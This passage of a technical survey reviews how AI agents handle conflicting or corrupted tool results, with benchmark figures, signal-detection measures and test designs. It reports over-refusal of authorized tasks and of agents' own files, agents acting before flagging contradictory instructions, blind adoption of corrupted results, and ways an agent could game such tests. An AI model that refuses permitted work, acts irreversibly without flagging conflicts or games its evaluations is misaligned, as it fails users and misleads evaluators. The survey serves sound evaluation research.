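Conflicting evidence was the hardest category. Contradictory instructions came next at 33%, and a missing tool was the easiest at 67%. In most failures, the model went ahead when it should have held back. When a model had completed the normal version of a task, it handled the version with conflicting evidence correctly only 32% of the time on average. With 30 pairs, each model's score in the last column has a margin of error of up to about 18 points, so the ranking in that column means little.

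In three categories, including conflicting evidence, the reason to hold back appears only in a tool's output. In 74% of the failures in these categories, the agent had already received that output when it went ahead, though it may not have noticed the problem. One task included a location log that placed the user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models examined reported this as an error, and some assumed that the user was "likely in transit". That assumption is plausible, since 7 km in ten minutes is an ordinary driving speed.

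The models also adjusted little for how much harm a mistake could do. On tasks where they should have held back, the judge classified 63% of responses as refusals when the task involved an action and 62% when it only required information. Under Chow's rule, agents should hold back more often before actions that are hard to undo. Sometimes the models reported the problem only after acting. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

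Liu and colleagues define correct behavior strictly, holding that an agent can't prefer one source over another without the user's guidance. This would rule out most of the weighting methods in the earlier sections. Because the matched tasks contain consistent evidence, an agent could pass every conflicting-evidence pair by reporting every mismatch it finds. The category therefore doesn't test whether an agent can recognize a conflict it should settle itself.

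In a task from another category, a record had the status "disputed", but two other fields showed that the dispute was over. Nine of eleven models correctly completed the task, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not proceed. Such caution can be harmful, as the tests with intrusion detectors showed.

Adding a warning to the prompt raised some models' scores and lowered another's. The strongest version required agents to verify the request, check that tool results didn't contradict it, and refuse or ask if any check failed. Gemini 3 Flash's score for passing both tasks rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it completed only 56.4% of the tasks it should have, down from 76.1%. It held back more often whether or not it should have completed the task, and its ability to tell the two kinds of task apart hardly changed. Developers should therefore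 test such an instruction on each model before relying on it.

### Measuring whether an answer acknowledges a conflict

A pass or fail doesn't show how well a longer answer represents a disagreement. *ConflictScore* measures this by splitting an answer into separate claims. A language model then compares each claim with each document and records whether the document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. This produces two scores, both of which should be low:

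- the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts
- for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict it, averaged over all claims

Suppose two sources give 18:32 as a flight's departure time and a third gives a different time. If an answer states only 18:32, the first score is 1 and the second is 1/3. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so all three can support a sentence that gives both times and names their sources. That support reduces both scores to zero.

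The labeling seems accurate. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of the cases without one. In a sample of 50 errors, 28 were mistakes in the answer key.

The researchers then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contentious subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. These are the shares of claims that were in dispute among the pages:

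| Model | No advice on conflicts | Told to hedge | Given detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions made almost no difference, but the metric may be partly responsible. The detailed rules required models to name their sources. If a report states that one site gives 18:15 and another gives 18:32, the program may split this into two claims and count each as disputed, even though the reader has learned what the disagreement is. A report that left out the disputed point would score better.

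Telling models where their search results conflicted helped them choose between a true and a false answer. Four models used search results to answer TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions, then reconsidered after seeing where the results conflicted. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, more than with a prompt that only asked them to consider the evidence carefully. On questions with a detected conflict, reconsidering corrected 37% to 74% of wrong answers and made 2% to 4% of right ones wrong.

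In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, but switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted this. The case shows a weakness acknowledged in the paper, which is that the metric gives every document the same weight. A single conspiracy site can therefore make a well-established claim count as disputed.

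### Whether to show every conflict

If agents should always let the user choose between conflicting sources, as Liu and colleagues propose, then they have to report every conflict they find. Cattan and colleagues take a more selective view, in which the right response depends on the kind of conflict:

| What the search results contain | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without adding doubts |
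| Different answers that can all be true | Combine them, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Describe the different views neutrally |
| Some outdated results | Use the newest information, with an optional mention of the older results |
| Some false or misleading results | Ignore them and use reliable ones |

The case for showing everything is that users can't correct a choice they don't know about. The agent may have picked the wrong source, and the user may know something that would resolve the conflict. Current agents are also far from warning users too much, as the tests by Yang and colleagues showed.

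Users would learn very little from warnings about every difference between search results. On the queries that Cattan and colleagues studied, an agent that flagged every difference would attach a warning to 65% of its answers, and fewer than 2% of those warnings would concern a falsehood. Ordinary queries would produce fewer warnings, but most would probably still concern harmless differences.

To settle a conflict silently, an agent has to recognize what kind of conflict it is. Giving a model the correct category raised the share of suitable responses by about 24 percentage points, but models often get the category wrong. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* tested 11 small, fast classifiers and two Gemini models in October 2026. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 70% of the time, and the classifiers were right 50% to 67% of the time. All of them did badly at identifying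 misinformation, although the test had only four examples. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the classifiers' choices, which is worrying if an agent relies on the classifiers to decide that a result is outdated.

The classifiers' confidence was more useful. When the researchers sent the least certain quarter of the queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's own for 8 of the 11 classifiers. An agent could use confidence similarly, settling a conflict without reporting it only when it is sure of both the category and the answer, and reporting the conflict otherwise.

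How much to show also depends on how people react to warnings, and this part of the argument rests mostly on assumptions. Cattan and colleagues based their categories on how a person would typically respond to each kind of conflict, and Liu and colleagues call their definition a convention. Dong and colleagues state that asking users too many questions frustrates them, but they model this as a fixed penalty per question and don't measure it.

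A simple formula shows why the missing evidence matters. Let h be the chance that a warning leads the user to avoid the loss from a wrong answer, and w the cost of reading it. The agent should show the conflict if:

(1 − p) × L × h > w

Suppose the agent is 95% sure, L is 10 and w is 0.1. If half of users would act on the warning in time (h = 0.5), it reduces the expected loss by 0.25, which is more than w, so the warning is worth showing. If users have seen so many trivial warnings that only one in ten would act on it (h = 0.1), the reduction is only 0.05, which is less than w, so it is not worth showing. Trivial warnings could therefore make important ones useless if they reduce h, but experiments with users would have to establish whether they do.

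An agent that has settled a conflict can leave it out of the answer and put the rejected value and its source in a note that the user can open. It can also log the conflict to help the developer find faulty tools.

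## Measuring distrust and its cost

An agent that rejects every result would be useless in practice, but it would have a perfect adoption rate of zero in a test made up entirely of corrupted results. A test must therefore include correct results, as did the one in which Yang and colleagues found that a suspicious prompt can lower accuracy. It should also measure the false distrust rate, the share of correct results that the agent flags as wrong or rejects.

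### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 tool results are wrong, and that an agent catches 90% of the wrong ones but has a false distrust rate of 10%. It raises 18 correct alarms. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct results, so only 16% of its alarms are right. That share depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
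|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Errors may well be rare in ordinary web search. Cattan and colleagues found false or misleading results for only about 1% of their queries, with about nine results per query. They suggest that search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

At the 3.2% false distrust rate that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi measured with required reflection, the agent would raise about 31 false alarms instead of 98. Their sample was so small, however, that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 160. To be reasonably sure that an agent's rate is below 1%, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 300 correct results.

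As in the rule for declining to answer, whether the alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error does compared with a false alarm. With 98 false alarms for 18 avoided errors, the agent does better than one that trusts everything only if an undetected error is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. With 31 false alarms, the threshold falls to 1.7 times.

False alarms also add up over a long task. With a false distrust rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten tool calls and stops at the first alarm would stop 65% of the tasks in which every result was correct. With a rate of 3.2%, it would stop 28%.

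### Separating ability from suspicion

An agent can catch more wrong results by getting better at recognizing them or simply by rejecting more results of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the two separately. It assumes that each result arouses some amount of suspicion, which varies along a bell curve. The curve for wrong results lies further towards high suspicion than the curve for correct ones, and the agent flags a result when its suspicion passes a threshold. Two formulas describe the agent:

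d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of wrong results that the agent flags, and the false alarm rate is its false distrust rate. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The first number, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the agent tells good results from bad. The second, c, is the position of the threshold and measures how readily the agent distrusts results overall. A negative c means the agent distrusts readily.

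| Agent | Hit rate | False distrust rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.58 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |
| Flags half the results at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| The agent in the first example | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Same ability, more suspicious | 96% | 22% | 2.56 | −0.5 |
| Same ability, less suspicious | 78% | 4% | 2.56 | 0.5 |

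Rejecting everything shows no more ability than trusting everything. The first two rows need an adjustment because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses a standard one, which adds a half to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total. The table assumes 100 wrong and 100 correct results. With 20 wrong and 980 correct results, the same adjustment would give the agent that rejects everything a d′ of −1.3, which is purely an artifact. A test should therefore contain similar numbers of both, and the tester can apply the real proportion of errors afterwards.

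That proportion also determines the best threshold:

best c = log(correct results ÷ wrong results × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error) ÷ d′

For an agent with a d′ of 2.56 and 20 wrong results per 1,000:

| Cost of a missed error, in false alarms | Best c | Wrong results caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 8 of 20 | 2 or 3 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 15 of 20 | 28 |
| 49 | 0 | 18 of 20 | 98 |

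If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the agent should let more than half of the wrong results through. It would then make about 14 mistakes per 1,000 results, compared with 20 if it trusted everything and 100 if it kept its threshold at zero.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that allows different widths. It also describes the area under the ROC curve, a measure that doesn't require bell curves. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong result arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 50% for an agent with no ability to tell them apart and about 96% for a d′ of 2.56. A tester needs graded ratings of suspicion to calculate it, because a yes or no for each result gives only one point on the ROC curve.

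### What prompts and steering change

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to 13 models' refusals of unsafe and safe requests. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Making the prompt more explicit and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, and the models refused more of both the unsafe and the safe requests. But d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

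The labels in this study are somewhat noisy. A small Llama model classified the responses, and its final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 checked responses. The three strongest models also received only about 30 requests each. Still, all 13 models had a lower c when prompts emphasized refusing than when they emphasized answering, and the stricter warning had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.7 in the abstention tests.

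A single accuracy figure can hide opposite faults. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on a test of when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b was right 65% of the time and Phi-3.5-mini 64%, averaged over cases that required the tool and cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

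The researchers then changed the models' thresholds by activation steering, the method that had mixed effects on trust in tools. Steering increased how often a Mistral model called the tool from 37% to 55% of cases, while the model's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. Training models to imitate their own steered copies also moved the threshold without a significant change in ability. Training them on correct answers improved ability but moved the threshold too. Developers can therefore try a prompt or steering first if an agent has the wrong threshold, but an agent that can't tell good results from bad needs better training or better evidence.

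### Paired runs in ToxicBench

Tao and Yin's experiments with altered data-analysis results use ToxicBench, a benchmark they released in September 2026. It runs each task once with correct tool results and once with corrupted ones, keeping the question, model and source tables the same. Because the source tables don't change, an agent can often recover the right answer by reading their rows.

With GPT-5.4-mini in three agent frameworks, corruption reduced success on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points:

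| Framework | Success with correct results | Success with corruption | Runs that received a corrupted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% |

The tables were small and artificial, with a median of about five rows in the numerical tasks, so these figures don't show how often real analysis would fail.

Success alone doesn't reveal how an agent went wrong. Among the runs that received a corrupted result, Tao and Yin therefore measure four other behaviors as well as adoption:

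- **Checking:** after the false result, the agent made a new tool call that produced relevant evidence.
- **Blind compliance:** the agent adopted the false result without checking it or pointing out a problem.
- **Adoption after checking:** the agent checked and still gave the false answer.
- **Recovery:** the agent checked or pointed out a problem, then gave the right answer.

Error rates should count only runs in which the agent received the false result, because an agent can't resist something it never saw. For example, in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 called a corrupted image-analysis tool in only 8 of 15 cases. Its error rate was 20% over all 15 cases but 37.5% over those 8.

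In their main test, only the first suitable result was false, so simply running the task again could help, as described earlier. Tao and Yin therefore included a plain second attempt as a control when they compared four protocols, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Protocol | Success with correct results | Success with one corrupted result | Average time with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 89% | 17 seconds |
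| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 99% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| A second attempt told to check the first answer | 92% | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a general checklist for both attempts | 98% | 97% | 40 seconds |

A plain second attempt did at least as well as either checking protocol. Without that control, the checklist would have appeared to improve success by eight points, though the agent could have gained as much by trying again.

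The 92% suggests that checking lowered success by seven points when the tools were right, but this may be a scoring error. On a separate set of 20 tasks, human raters judged all four protocols right on every run where the tools returned correct results. For runs with corrupted results, they raised the plain checking protocol's success rate from 80% to 100% because the scoring program had missed right answers. The extra time is more certain, since every protocol with a second attempt took about twice as long.

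The findings changed when later tool results could also be false. With every eligible result corrupted, the agents checked in at least 90% of the affected runs and never complied blindly, but they still adopted false answers. On numerical tasks, agents using the checklist protocol adopted false answers at a rate of 11%, compared with 20% and 27% for the other two protocols with a second attempt. On 13 tasks that combined several tables, the rates were 8% with the checklist and 38% with each of the others. But on tasks about labels and the meaning of data, the checklist did worse, at 12% compared with 3% and 5%.

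In 101 runs across all levels of repeated corruption, agents adopted a false answer after checking. In 78 of these runs, every relevant check returned corrupted evidence, so a high checking rate is a poor measure of resistance.

Another policy made the agent abstain whenever its two attempts disagreed. This eliminated blind compliance, but when the tool results were correct, the agent succeeded on only 65% of 20 numerical tasks and 60% of 10 others. A ranking based on blind compliance alone would have put this policy at the top despite these failures.

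### Over-refusal and false alarms in practice

Agents can be too suspicious even of their own working files. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of research tasks for coding agents, some agents refused to edit the files they were given because the code might be malicious. The researchers added a statement that the files belonged to the agents, but Claude Opus 4.7 still refused in one run.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of over-refusal with four versions of each task. The versions differed in whether the task looked risky and whether the agent had permission for it, but the tools and workflow were similar. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky.

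| Model | Unauthorized actions blocked | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

Kimi K3 blocked as many unauthorized actions as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorized tasks, so blocking that many didn't require all of GPT-5.5's caution. If every uncompleted task counts as a false alarm, the standard Qwen model has a d′ of 1.6 and a c of −1.1, and the uncensored version has a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0.4. This calculation is rough, because some tasks failed for reasons other than caution, but it suggests that the uncensored version is far less cautious and about equally able to tell authorized tasks from unauthorized ones.

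The researchers also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts. On average, it raised completion of the risky-looking authorized tasks by 18.2 percentage points and blocking of unauthorized actions by 5.4 points. Changing the threshold alone could not improve both measures, so an agent that improves on both has become better at telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

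Prompt-injection detectors, which screen tool results before the agent reads them, have a similar problem. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on harmless results obtained by replaying the tool calls that solve each task in two agent benchmarks. False alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One popular detector flagged 30% of the results in one benchmark, which would have stopped 69% of its tasks. Another classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence.

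A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text was a poor predictor of how often it stopped tasks. The detector that stopped 69% of the tasks had flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Developers should therefore measure false alarms on the agent's own tool results and count the tasks those alarms would stop.

Adjusting a detector's threshold doesn't always help. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a detector that did almost perfectly on its standard test but flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts. No threshold on any of the three detectors they trained combined good detection with a false alarm rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained.

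### A test with five conditions

The following design is a synthesis. None of the studies described here has run all of it, although researchers have tested most of its parts separately. It gives the agent the same kind of question in five situations, shown here for a flight's actual departure time:

| Condition | What the sources say | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean agreement | All give the correct time | Give it without a warning |
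| Honest conflict | Some give the gate time and others the takeoff time, all correctly | Explain the difference |
| One wrong source | One site has a false time, and independent sources have the right one | Give the right time |
| Wrong majority of copies | Three sites repeat one site's mistake, and the airport log is right | Count the copies as one source and check |
| Lone correct dissenter | Unconnected sites all list the scheduled time as the actual one, and only the airport log is right | Check, then follow the log |

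The last two conditions look alike in a vote but test different skills. The agent can discover that copied sites share an origin, but the sources that contradict a lone dissenter are unconnected, so the agent has to rely on the dissenter's better record or check the evidence.

Each of the last three conditions also needs a counterpart in which the sources agree and disagree in the same pattern but the other side is right. Otherwise an agent could do well by always siding with the minority. For the same reason, the honest conflicts should appear alongside real contradictions with similar wording.

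ToxicBench's paired runs cover clean results and some single errors. Cattan and colleagues tested how models respond to honest conflicts. The citation-chain experiments covered wrong majorities whose pages cited one weak source. Zhang tested one to three wrong detectors out of four. The case with three wrong also tests a lone correct dissenter, but the wrong detectors always gave the same label, so the test doesn't separate copying from coincidence. The full set of mirror images has been tested least.

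A wrong source can also make an agent too suspicious. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether items were harmful. When the models voted alone, the majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless items. After they saw a message from another reviewer that gave the wrong label, the majority flagged all of the harmless items. The condition with one wrong source should therefore include a source that falsely reports a problem.

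### Comparing the agent's trust with the Bayesian weight

The five conditions show whether the agent reaches the right answer, but not whether its distrust is calibrated, meaning that it gives each source the weight its reliability warrants. To measure calibration, a tester can vary a source's reliability in steps and compare each change in the agent's belief with the change Bayes' rule requires. For a source with accuracy r on a question with four possible answers, the log-odds should change by the weight given earlier, log(3r ÷ (1 − r)).

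Suppose the agent gave an answer a probability of 40% before the source named it:

| Accuracy of the source | Correct change in log-odds | Correct new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.10 | 18% |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 67% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 86% |
| 90% | 3.30 | 95% |

The tester then plots the agent's actual changes against the correct ones. If the agent is calibrated, the points lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. A flat line means the agent ignores reliability. If the line is above zero at 25% accuracy, the agent is following a source that provides no information.

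Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran this comparison on two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B. Both moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. They could move away from an answer when told it was wrong, but they didn't infer this from a source's terrible record. Models of this size are far behind the best current ones, so the test mainly shows that the method works.

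Stronger models may handle a stated reliability better but still fail to revise it. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave models a description of a task, a statement that the description was 50% reliable, and some examples. The examples were evidence about whether the description was relevant, so a Bayesian would have used them to update the description's weight. GPT-6 Sol kept that weight nearly fixed.

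Discounting a source at the start and dropping it after it proves wrong are separate skills. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Qwen3-32B initially gave an unreliable source's figure a weight of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for a reliable one. After 16 contrary observations, it kept 45% of the unreliable figure and 83% of the reliable one. Gemma-3-12B discounted the unreliable source at first but didn't drop it, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. A test should therefore include a stated reliability and a record that sometimes contradicts it.

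The tester also needs the agent's answer without any tool, because how far an agent should defer depends on what it already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the source's reliability is best for every agent. Its formula gives the reliability above which consulting a source helps:

minimum reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong claim) ÷ (accuracy after a right claim − accuracy after a wrong claim)

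Suppose an agent answers correctly 60% of the time on its own, 95% of the time after seeing a correct claim and 20% of the time after seeing a wrong one. A source helps this agent if its claims are correct more than (60 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 53%, of the time. For a stronger agent with accuracies of 85%, 98% and 40%, the minimum is (85 − 40) ÷ (98 − 40), or 78%. A source that is correct 70% of the time would therefore help the first agent but harm the second.

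### Four scores

No single score can rank agents fairly across these conditions. Four together cover most of the ways to fail. One is the false distrust rate, and the others are as follows:

- **Accuracy** is the share of the agent's answers that are right.
- **Coverage** is the share of questions that it answers at all.
- **A proper scoring rule** grades the probabilities that it states. An agent gets its best expected score under such a rule by reporting what it really believes.

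A common proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, an agent that says 80% has an expected score of 0.16. Saying 100% would raise this to 0.20, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

The next table applies the four scores to a test in which half of the tool results are wrong and the agent can only accept a result or decline to answer:

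| Agent | Accuracy | Coverage | False distrust | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything and is always certain | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Rejects everything and is always certain | none | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything but always says 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Flags 90% of wrong results and 10% of correct ones | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.09 |

The last agent gives unflagged results a 90% chance of being true and flagged results a 10% chance. It has the lowest coverage of the three agents that answer anything, but that is appropriate because half of the results are wrong.

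*RefusalBench* (2025) already uses several such measures. It asks models to answer from flawed documents or give a specific reason for refusing, and reports false refusals, missed refusals and calibration separately.

A tester should also report the Brier score separately for each kind of tool. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), search makes agents more overconfident than running code does. A failed program usually returns an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, which the agent may mistake for support.

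### How an agent could game the test

An agent trained on artificial errors may learn to recognize the style of the program that planted them instead of learning to recognize false claims. Liu's detectors illustrate this danger. With a false alarm rate of 1%, one caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark but only 2% in another. Its training data had included more than a thousand inputs from the first benchmark, though none of the attack texts used in the test.

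To prevent this, a tester can use real errors from tool logs and keep some kinds of error out of the training data. The tester can also rewrite some correct results with the same program that creates the false ones. If an agent flags these correct results, it is detecting the rewriting rather than the error.

Careless corruption can make an agent look resistant too. Tao and Yin ran 24 tasks in which a tool returned the same value in three formats. The agent was right 20 times when they changed only one of the three, but never when they changed all three.

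A second way to game the test is to learn what share of results is usually wrong. If half of the results in training were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold for the agent with a d′ of 2.56 would be zero, and it would learn to flag 90% of wrong results and 10% of correct ones. In a setting where only 2% of results are wrong, it would then match the agent in the first example, with 98 false alarms for every 18 wrong results it flags.

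The tester should therefore vary the share of wrong results between sessions, including some sessions with none, while keeping the overall numbers of correct and wrong results similar. Telling the agent the share may not be enough. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged texts after learning how common each kind was. Some adjusted their judgments too little and others too much, and the size of the adjustment depended on the wording.

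A proper scoring rule only partly solves this problem. If 2% of results are wrong, an agent that says "98% likely to be true" for every result gets a Brier score of 0.0196. The agent with a d′ of 2.56, giving the correct probability after each flag, gets 0.0172. The scores are almost the same although the first agent can't tell wrong results from right ones, so the tester should report d′ as well.

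Finally, an agent may hedge by adding "sources may differ" to every answer or by listing every value it has seen. The clean-agreement condition exposes the first habit, because every warning there is unnecessary. The tester can penalize the second by requiring a probability for each candidate answer, adding up to 100%. An agent that spreads its probability over every value then scores poorly whenever the evidence clearly favors one.
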